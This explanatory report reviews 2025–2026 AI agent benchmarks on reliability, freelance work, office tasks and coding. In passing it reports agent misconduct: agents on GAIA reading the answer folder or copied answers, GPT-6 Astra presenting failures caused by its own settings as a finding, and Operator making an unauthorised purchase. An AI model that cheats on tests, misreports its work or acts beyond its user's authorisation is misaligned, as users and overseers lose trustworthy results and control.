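The results partly support the objection. Across both benchmarks, the six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate. But agents with similar accuracy can differ a good deal in consistency. Three agents with about 50% accuracy have outcome consistency scores of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.73. On GAIA, two agents that solve 25.7% and 76.2% of the tasks have the same overall reliability, 0.82.

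The metrics are meant to be independent of accuracy, but outcome consistency is only partly so. An agent with 95% accuracy can't have a true consistency below 0.81, however its failures are spread, while an agent with 60% accuracy can be as low as 0.04. An agent can also score well by failing consistently. On GAIA, the least accurate agent solves 12.9% of the tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as the most accurate agent.

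In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent doing high-stakes work without supervision would have to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They are less concerned about tools whose output a person reviews, because the reviewer can catch the mistakes.

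They also acknowledge that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because accuracy is improving faster. If the trend in their data continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Their data can't show whether they're right, since none of the agents is anywhere near 99%.

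### Corrections and limits

The preprint's formula for outcome consistency mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs didn't all agree, so a 4–1 split counted the same as a 3–2 split. Four readers spotted the error, and the final version uses the formula above. The preprint's scores, which ranged from 30% to 75%, are still informative if read as the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

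The corrected formula gives scores that are a little too high when there are only five runs. The erratic agent's true score is 0.04, but it would average about 0.23 in five-run tests, because an agent with a 60% chance of success will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck.

The Princeton team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a folder that the agents could open, and some agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers. Before the final version, the team closed these loopholes and fixed a fault that had made agents fail every task that included an Excel file.

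The study's two benchmarks also cover only a small part of what people use agents for, and the team ran each benchmark with a single scaffold. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's analysis of the transcripts, which the paper lists as a weakness.

### ShellBench

The newest models in the Princeton study are from May 2026. In November, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra, on 100 everyday tasks, like choosing a restaurant or replying to a clinic about an appointment. The tasks are based on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. Each comes with a folder of realistic files (a median of 188), some of them out of date or contradictory. Nearly every model ran in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in every combination, for a total of 53,100 runs.

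| | Single attempt | At least one of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and scaffolds | 44.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 75.1% | 48.8% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 62.5%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have succeeded all three times on 24% of the tasks and at least once on 95%. It actually succeeded every time on about half of the tasks, failed every time on a quarter, and had mixed results on the rest, which is somewhat closer to the results of the predictable agent. METR saw a similar mixture when it ran GPT-5 six times on each of its longer tasks.

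Some of the mixed results may come from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models under test, graded the work on 90 of the 100 tasks. It agreed with human graders on about 90% of the individual criteria they checked. But when the researchers had 40 unchanged submissions judged repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An agent that did equally good work three times could therefore appear inconsistent.

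Average scores differed little between scaffolds, ranging from 42.9% to 45.2%, but the choice of scaffold could matter a great deal for a particular model. Astra succeeded three times in a row on 54.7% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex and on 37.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The Princeton study's use of only one scaffold per benchmark is therefore a more serious limitation. *ShellBench*'s lead author works at the OpenClaw Foundation, and the OpenClaw scaffold came first, but only by a hundredth of a percentage point.

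Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of all runs, and the three leading models did so in 9.4% to 12.2%. Even among runs that met every correctness criterion, about one in ten failed on safety, for example by revealing a private calendar entry in a reply. These figures don't measure harm, and some of the safety criteria partly test whether an answer is complete. Among the tasks chosen for public release, agents most often failed a criterion that required a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an answer that didn't mention the pickup counted as unsafe.

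The grading was also strict on correctness, because a run passed only if it met every criterion. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name all the files used to make the decision. The request asked for those files, but someone who mainly wanted a place to eat might have been happy with most of these answers.

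## Whole jobs judged by people

Those restaurant answers failed on a requirement that many users wouldn't have cared about. An agent can also meet every written requirement and still produce work the client wouldn't pay for, because an automatic test checks only what its author thought to specify. Someone who commissions a logo has unwritten standards, and may not notice that the lettering is illegible at a small size until they see it on a business card.

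METR found the same problem in software when it judged agents' work as a whole. Code can pass all its tests and still duplicate a function the project already has, or be so tangled that nobody can safely change it.

A whole job can also fail in more ways than a single task. A client who orders a floor plan, a 3D model and a set of pictures expects to get all of them and expects them to show the same room. Small failure rates compound across these requirements, much as they do across the steps of a long task.

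### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety, a US organisation that warns about the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI released a test built from paid freelance work. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each of 550 samples of their past work. They added a few dozen projects from other sources, then discarded incomplete or unsuitable projects from the whole pool, leaving 240.

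Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the deliverable the professional produced. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, video, audio, product design and data analysis. Earlier tests of agents mostly involved software, research and writing, which make up a much smaller part of freelance work.

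An agent receives the brief and the files, along with a list of the file formats that the evaluators can open. A trained evaluator then compares the agent's deliverable with the professional's and gives it one of three marks:

1. It is worse than the professional's work, and a reasonable client wouldn't accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
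3. It would be acceptable and is better than the professional's work.

The automation rate is the share of projects that receive a 2 or a 3. The researchers first tried scoring each project against a detailed checklist, but a deliverable could satisfy the checklist and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. So the evaluators judge the work as a whole and explain their score in writing.

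Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement among them. But because nearly every deliverable fails, two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% would also agree about 94% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on borderline work. Such agreement matters more as agents improve.

The evaluators also know which deliverable is the professional's, which could bias them in its favour. A score of 100% would be a very high standard even for people, because a second competent freelancer given the same 240 briefs would presumably do worse than the first on some of them.

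### From 2.5% to a reported 41.3%

The best agent at launch was Manus, which completed 2.5% of the projects. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that a panel of 40 judges assessed the work and that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 later raised the top score to 4.2%.

The large increases came later. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three models, led by Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1% for the same model.

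The highest figure so far is 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, attributes the figure to the index's ranking of 10 November. The article is second-hand and gives little detail about how the test was run, so the figure is less well established than the July results, which the Center for AI Safety published itself.

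| Agent | Result published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | November 2026 | 17.1% | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
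| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. Scale Labs says the ranking is based on the 230 projects it keeps private, but the rates match whole numbers out of 240. The November figures do too, which slightly supports the Dutch report.

With so few projects, small differences could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, for example, are only five projects apart. The ranking has no confidence intervals, but sampling error would put Fable 5 between about 11% and 20%. The rise from six projects to 38 is far too large to be due to chance, and so is the rise to 99 if the report is accurate.

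Fable 5.2 accounts for most of the latest rise. Without it, the best score would have gone from 15.8% in July to 21.3% in November. Fable 5.2 completed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1, which had completed only five more than Fable 5. That larger jump could reflect a much better model, a change in the testing conditions, or both, and the Dutch report doesn't give enough detail to tell.

According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety wrote on X that the score doubles every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling time fits the figures so far, but the article points out that the second claim is a forecast and that a percentage can't keep doubling. One more doubling would take the score to 83%, and a second would take it past 100%.

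### What changed besides the model

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from more favorable test conditions. At launch, agents could spend at most $30 per project. The testers tried them in two environments, one for typed commands and one for operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard, and reported the better result.

By July 2026, agents could do both in the same run. Anthropic's models worked in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs. They had up to 24 hours and a $50 budget per project, and a powerful graphics processor for jobs that needed one. Fable 5's budget was $150 because Anthropic charges more for its output.

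The Center for AI Safety had noticed that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, so it also gave each one a critic, a second agent that reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief. The first agent revises until the critic is satisfied or the budget runs out. The Center says this improved results, but it gives no scores for the same model with and without the critic, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models.

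Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 can be compared more directly because both had the newer set-up, and Fable 5 still completed nearly twice as many projects. It could spend three times as much, but its prices were higher, so the larger budget would have bought less than three times as much work.

Higher budgets also affect whether an agent is worth hiring. Suppose a client tries the agent first and pays a freelancer if it fails. This saves money only if

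cost of the agent's attempt < chance of success × freelancer's fee

An attempt at a $200 project with a 15.8% chance of success has to cost less than about $32 to be worth making. With a 41.3% chance, the maximum is about $83. Both figures hold only if cheap and expensive projects are equally likely to succeed, and they leave out the client's time for checking. Fable 5's spending limit in July was $150, though it may have spent less.

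The index has its own measure of savings, which Mazeika and colleagues call autoflation. It compares the cost of hiring a person for every project with the cost of using whichever successful option is cheapest:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful option) / (total cost using people)

Autoflation is the saving for a client who knows in advance which projects an agent will complete. Suppose an agent attempts ten $200 projects for $30 each and completes two. Using the agent for those two and people for the other eight would cost 8 × $200 + 2 × $30 = $1,660, compared with $2,000 for people alone, so autoflation is 17%. But the client would also have paid $240 for the eight failed attempts, which reduces the real saving to 5%.

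### Which projects succeed

At launch, the few successes were mostly in producing audio (making sound effects or separating a voice from music), creating images such as logos and advertisements, writing reports, and finding data. These jobs often call for a single file, and image and sound generators can do much of the work.

Scale Labs sorted the failures from that period into overlapping groups. The work was poor in 45.6% of them, with some drawings that looked like a child's. It was incomplete in 35.7%, with missing files or videos that stopped early. Technical faults such as corrupt or empty files affected 17.6%, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

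Many of these early failures, such as empty files, would have been easy for the client to spot. By July the faults were often subtler, as three examples published by the Center for AI Safety show.

In the first, a client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier agents' attempts, but up close the prongs holding the stone were crude. In the second, a tree-care company wanted a 60-second animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover. The newer models' animations were smoother and matched the sound better. The third required a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. Of the three agents, Fable 5 produced the best version. The Center wouldn't have accepted Fable 5's work on any of the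 three as finished.

The kinds of project that Fable 5.2 completes are harder to identify. Welingelichte Kringen lists audio, images, reports and data as the areas where AI does best, but Scale Labs gave the same list at launch, when the best agent completed six projects. The list is therefore not based on the other 93 projects that Fable 5.2 completes.

Agents do worse on METR's software tasks as the tasks get longer, but in this index their success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the time a professional needed. The Center for AI Safety gives transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as examples of work that can be quick for a person but that agents still can't do. Agents finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. So a freelancer can't judge how exposed a job is from how long it takes.

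### AI judges are too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge, an agent that opened both deliverables in the appropriate programs, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the work of the agent being tested. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier agents was close to the human evaluators' 3.3%, then used it to evaluate two newer models.

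| Model | Human evaluators accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it might be good enough to compare two agents. But it would be a poor guide to which work to accept, because even if it had accepted every GPT-5.5 deliverable that people accepted, about two-thirds of its acceptances would have been wrong.

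The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails because evaluating a project takes the same skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5's picture of the bathroom looked fine, but it came from an image generator and didn't show the 3D model that GPT-5.5 had built, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry, and an agent that struggles to operate 3D software is likely to skip that step.

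The critic may also be part of the explanation. In the July set-up, an agent keeps revising until an AI reviewer approves the work. This removes the faults an AI reviewer can detect and leaves the rest, so a second AI judge will tend to overrate the work even if it is as good a judge as before. The Center doesn't discuss this possibility, and testing it would require running the judge on the same models' work with and without a critic.

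AI graders do better when the question is narrower. In *ShellBench*, people and GPT-6.1 Sol graded work one criterion at a time and mostly agreed. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, its test of professional tasks, agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI doesn't regard the grader as a full substitute for experts.

Agents also score higher on some professional tasks whose outcomes testers can verify directly. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 such tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% of them and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%, about twice their reported scores on the Remote Labor Index. The two tests contain different work, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of human judging, but a reader's impression of either model would depend heavily on which score they saw.

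### Work that a research organisation does itself

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, began testing agents on its own staff's work in February 2026. For *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave leading agents three tasks that people at Epoch had done, most of them similar to his own work. The agents failed all three, though Ho expected agents to succeed by the end of the decade.

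Epoch then expanded the experiment into a regular series, the Epoch Automation Reports. The series covers five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would expect from an employee. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results for six models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric on average.

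Epoch would hand over a task at a score of 100%, and it would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of an employee's job. The items that the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

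One task was to run a pilot experiment on several AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text each model could generate, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. This was an ordinary mistake that a person might also have made. But Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own settings had caused them.

In another task, models had to design a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch's style. Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. Agents generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

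These two failures would take a supervisor very different amounts of time to find. Anyone can see in a moment that a chart is cluttered. The faulty experiment produced a plausible finding, and a supervisor who read only the conclusions would have no reason to doubt it. To find the mistake, they would have to look at the settings or the individual runs. The wrong spreadsheet total was hard to spot in the same way, but here a research conclusion depended on the mistake.

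Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic effects lag behind its test scores because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that meets 65% of a standard. On this view, the effects arrive as models pass 100% on one task after another. But their own example suggests a lower threshold. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step. That success rate was enough, presumably because a bad chart is easy to recognise and quick to remake.

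In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered another six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general AI capability. Again, none met Epoch's standard for employees. This is compatible with Fable 5.2's reported 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because that index counts how many separate freelance projects an agent completes, whereas Epoch judges whether it could hand an agent a recurring part of its work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once agents can do them, as it did with the charts, the remaining tasks will always be ones that agents fail. The reports also cover only one small organisation, whose staff have unusually high standards for charts.

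### What these tests leave out

Every brief in the Remote Labor Index contains enough information to complete the project, because the freelancer who did the work supplied it and the researchers filled any gaps. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want, and part of a freelancer's job is to find out. The researchers excluded projects that involve dealing with the client, such as tutoring and customer service. They also left out physical work, work whose results take months to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and some work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect (such as back-end programming).

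So the 41.3% figure applies only to these projects, not to remote work as a whole, as Welingelichte Kringen also points out. The index also doesn't measure clients' demand for freelancers, which is shifting as AI use grows, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026).

Leaving out the client also puts agents at a disadvantage. A client who received the ring with the crude prongs could ask for finer ones, and might have an acceptable ring an hour later. In the index, the agent's only reviewer is another AI, and the first version a person sees is the one that counts. The automation rate therefore probably underestimates what an agent can do for a client willing to supervise it, and overestimates how well it would handle a client with a vague request.

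The index also leaves out shared context. An employee knows which of two budgets the team agreed on, or that a colleague changed the deadline in a meeting, but the index puts everything the agent needs into one brief and one folder. AA-Briefcase, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, is closer to office work because it simulates projects lasting several weeks, with the relevant facts scattered across thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the best results but met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

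Meeting every criterion is a strict standard, as the restaurant task showed, so the 3% probably understates how useful the work was, and the kinds of mistake are more informative. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that can be found only by combining several sources. A manager who hasn't read those sources would probably miss those details too.

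## Why coding agents became useful before personal assistants

Much of the work AI companies hoped agents would take over in 2025 was office work in which the facts are scattered across messages and files. They released agents for office tasks and errands at about the same time as agents for programming, but the programming agents found a large market first.

### The products of 2025

Coding agents had no real head start over personal assistants as products. OpenAI released its first personal assistant agent, Operator, in January 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code followed in February and OpenAI's Codex in the spring. ChatGPT agent replaced Operator that summer.

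Operator used websites through the screen, as a person would. An earlier Anthropic feature, described in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* (Jackson, 2024), worked in much the same way. The scaffold sent the model a screenshot, the model calculated how many pixels to move the cursor across and down, and the scaffold clicked there and took another screenshot. The model could miss anything that appeared only briefly between screenshots. Anthropic acknowledged that the model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming. One user paid about $1.30 for the agent to open and categorise a single web address. During a recorded coding demonstration, the agent stopped coding and began browsing photos of Yellowstone National Park.

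Claude Code and Codex mostly avoid the screen and work with files and commands as text.

Claude Code's revenue was over half a billion dollars a year by September 2025, but the evidence on uptake of Operator and ChatGPT agent is little more than observers' judgments, so the size of the gap in use is uncertain.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, made the best-known case that AI agents were a disappointment in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and a colleague had said they could do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport replied that nobody had produced "the equivalent of Claude Code or Codex for other types of work". In one of his examples, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from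 a drop-down menu on a property website. He concluded that nobody yet knows how to build the digital employees the industry had promised.

### Office agents in 2026

As a description of 2025, Newport's claim holds up well. In 2026, companies did release agents for general office work, including Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, and the open-source agent OpenClaw gained a following. (One reader who had agreed with Newport wrote under his post that OpenClaw had changed their mind.)

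The new office agents borrow a good deal from coding agents. They write code, run it and manage files as well as click, and OpenAI now uses Codex itself for work on the screen. In tests for the benchmark paper *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, even though the tasks centred on desktop programs and websites. This approach can cause mistakes, as in a purchase-order task where GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below.

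AI agents can now do some office tasks fairly reliably. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work on 17 November and says the model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5% and 92.5%, depending on how often it failed the other questions. That is good enough to be useful to someone who can check the figures. It doesn't show that office agents have become as useful as coding agents, and there is no revenue figure for office agents to compare with Claude Code's.

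### What the benchmark scores hide

In October 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of the software problems in SWE-benchVerified, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's upgraded Claude AI model outperforms OpenAI-o1 in coding* (2024), but scored 14.9% on OSWorld's computer tasks, according to Jackson. People score 70–75% on OSWorld, and *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives their median time as about 112 seconds per task.

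By June 2026 the gap between coding and computer-use scores had apparently almost closed. In a table published by R&D World (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the computer tasks. In August the top system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reached 90.2%. Neither benchmark is a good guide to the work it represents, for different reasons.

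SWE-bench takes its problems from real repairs to 12 open-source projects. An agent gets a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and must produce a change that passes tests it can't see. Some of these tests check the repair, and others check that nothing else broke. When researchers released the benchmark in 2023, the best model solved under 2% of the problems. Scores have since risen to 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected with expert help in 2024 to remove faulty ones, so part of the rise comes from the change of problems.

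Many faulty problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review in which engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The tests often required details missing from the problem description. In one problem, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

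Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original repair exactly when given a fragment of the problem's description. This casts doubt on the highest scores. If Anthropic ran all 500 problems, Fable 5 failed only 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Some of those passes may be good guesses, but memorization is a more likely explanation for many of them.

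OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Coding agents improved enormously after 2023, but these scores can't show by how much.

A simpler problem with the original OSWorld is that its tasks are too short. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent must file an expense claim by reading the policy, collecting receipts from email, matching them to bank charges and finding an employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain.

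Each task has about 27 checkpoints, which allows two very different scores. If sᵢ is the share of the credit that an agent earns on task i, and there are N tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them as

partial score = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that earned 96% of the credit on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full-completion score of zero. In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% in *GPT-6 Astra*, but that was a partial score on the 82 tasks that work without internet access. The partial score in June was 54.8%, on all 108 tasks.

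The table uses Steel's ranking as it stood in late November.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on 82 tasks |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

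The modifications seem to matter. Anthropic's figures, reproduced by the software company Vellum, show Opus 5 fully completing 39.6% of tasks, eight percentage points more than in Snorkel AI's run. Even on the highest figures, agents left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

They were also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in the authors' run, or around $350 for each task it fully completed.

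### How far screen work lagged behind software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already measured a large gap between the two kinds of work. It estimated the best agents' 50% time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. These horizons ranged from about 50 minutes to over 200 minutes for software, contest maths and science questions, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in a browser or on a desktop.

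The horizons for screen work were growing about as fast as those for coding, so METR put screen work about two years behind. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, which take roughly two years at four months each.

The size of the gap is a rough estimate. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on software tasks, then calculated the horizon that would produce the reported average. But later results suggest a large gap remained in 2026. On OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed only 20–24%. Their predecessors, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 5.7 and 12 hours on METR's software tasks. OSWorld 2.0 is stricter, because one missed checkpoint out of 27 counts as failure, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

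People usually give five reasons why coding agents are ahead of personal assistants: the interface is text, success is easy to reward in training, tests catch mistakes, changes can be undone, and the user is an expert. The last two can't explain the gap METR measured, because a benchmark resets after every run and no user reviews the work. They can only help explain why people adopted coding agents.

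### Why agents got better at code

Coding agents had a clear advantage at first because they worked in text. METR notes that the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents' time horizons were about as short on WebArena, a set of web tasks in which agents receive the page's underlying structure as text, so inaccurate clicking can't fully explain the short horizons.

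Finding the right item on a screen has become less of a problem for agents. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents mostly failed for other reasons, such as forgetting a constraint, missing a message or guessing when they should have asked. Timing is still a weakness, however. In a hotel-booking task with a moving pop-up, the close button had moved by the time the agent clicked.

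Training probably explains more of coding agents' head start. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. This works best when attempts are easy to score, as they are for code that comes with tests. METR found similar time horizons for software and contest maths, which also has easily scored answers but has no expert user and no tests to run along the way.

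Automatic scoring may not fully explain the gap, since a program also scores OSWorld's tasks and agents still lagged there. Another difference may be how much practice material is available. Public code repositories contain many real fixes with tests attached. Companies rarely publish complete office workflows, which often involve sensitive data, so the OSWorld 2.0 team had to write most of its tasks itself and build 31 websites to run them on.

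If a shortage of practice was the problem, scores should rise quickly once developers have suitable tasks. Anthropic's models went from 14.9% to 86.0% in under two years across the original OSWorld tasks and their corrected version. But better general models could have produced the same rise, so the scores alone aren't evidence enough that practice was the cause.

Tests also alert an agent to its mistakes while it works, which office software often doesn't do. On OSWorld 2.0's claim task, agents submitted reports with wrong fields or missing documents. Across all the tasks, agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

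Even for code, tests are an imperfect check. In OpenAI's second audit, human reviewers judged that the main defect in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. An agent can run such tests, see them all pass and stop before the fix is complete. A programmer therefore still has to check code that passes its tests, though there is less to check.

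### Why programmers adopted them

Programmers can let an agent try things because its mistakes are usually easy to reverse. Version-control software keeps earlier versions of the code, and an agent's work can wait in a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the code base. People have less protection when an assistant acts on their live accounts. Operator, for example, made a purchase its user hadn't authorised. A developer can make the assistant ask for approval before each action of this kind, but then the user has to be available to answer.

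This advantage comes more from how programmers work than from code itself. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a software project to a code-sharing site with a secret access key still inside, and deleting the key afterwards wouldn't make it secret again. Outside programming, someone who lets an agent edit a copy of a report can discard the result as easily as a programmer can.

It is harder to tell how much the user's expertise matters. Programmers can spot a poor code change by reading it, but anyone can tell whether an agent has ordered the right dinner. The bigger problem with errands is that they offer little time to save. Suppose an errand takes 112 seconds by hand, like the median OSWorld task, and the user spends 30 seconds briefing the agent and 30 seconds checking its work, then does the errand by hand if the agent has failed. At a 40% success rate, roughly what the best systems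 scored in 2025, delegating takes an average of 127 seconds, which is longer than doing the errand by hand. At 86% it takes 76 seconds, which saves just over half a minute.

Users could save more time by delegating longer tasks, but agents tend to fail them. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task. That is much less than a person would need, but the saving disappears if the user has to go back through emails and bank records to find one wrong field. A programmer, by contrast, can often hand over an hour's work and check it in a few minutes with the help of tests.

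Expertise probably helps most before the agent's work is checked. An expert can divide a job sensibly, state the constraints and notice early when an agent has misunderstood. Agents did badly at these points on OSWorld 2.0. But none of these benchmarks compares expert and inexperienced users of the same agent, so this explanation is plausible but largely untested.

A reader of Newport's post suggested a commercial reason as well. Coding agents appeal to executives who want to save money and control large budgets, while an agent that books flights mainly helps consumers. That could explain why companies kept investing in coding, but not why the assistants they did release worked so poorly.

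### Software without a programmer

The Remote Labor Index complicates this account. Its few early successes were mostly in audio, images, reports and data, and software projects usually failed, like nearly everything else. If agents were simply better at software than at other work, software projects should have done best.

This pattern rests on a handful of successes, and the index leaves out back-end programming, where automatic tests are especially useful. Still, the result counts against the idea that agents need a program to check their work, because agents produced some acceptable logos and no automatic test can measure whether a logo is good.

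A freelance software project has many parts that must work together. Someone using Claude Code can point out along the way that a button does nothing, but agents in the index get no such feedback from a client. The index therefore gives good reason to doubt that coding agents could replace a programmer on a whole project, but it is only weak evidence against their usefulness to programmers.

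## Randomized trials of developers working with AI

Timing programmers at their own work, with and without AI tools, is a more direct way to find out whether the tools help. But a programmer fixes a given bug only once, so nobody can observe how long the same fix would have taken under the other condition. Comparing a developer's AI tasks with their other tasks doesn't solve this problem if the developer chose which tasks to use AI for. A developer who gives an agent the quick chores and does the hard design work by hand will spend less time on the AI tasks even if the agent saves no time.

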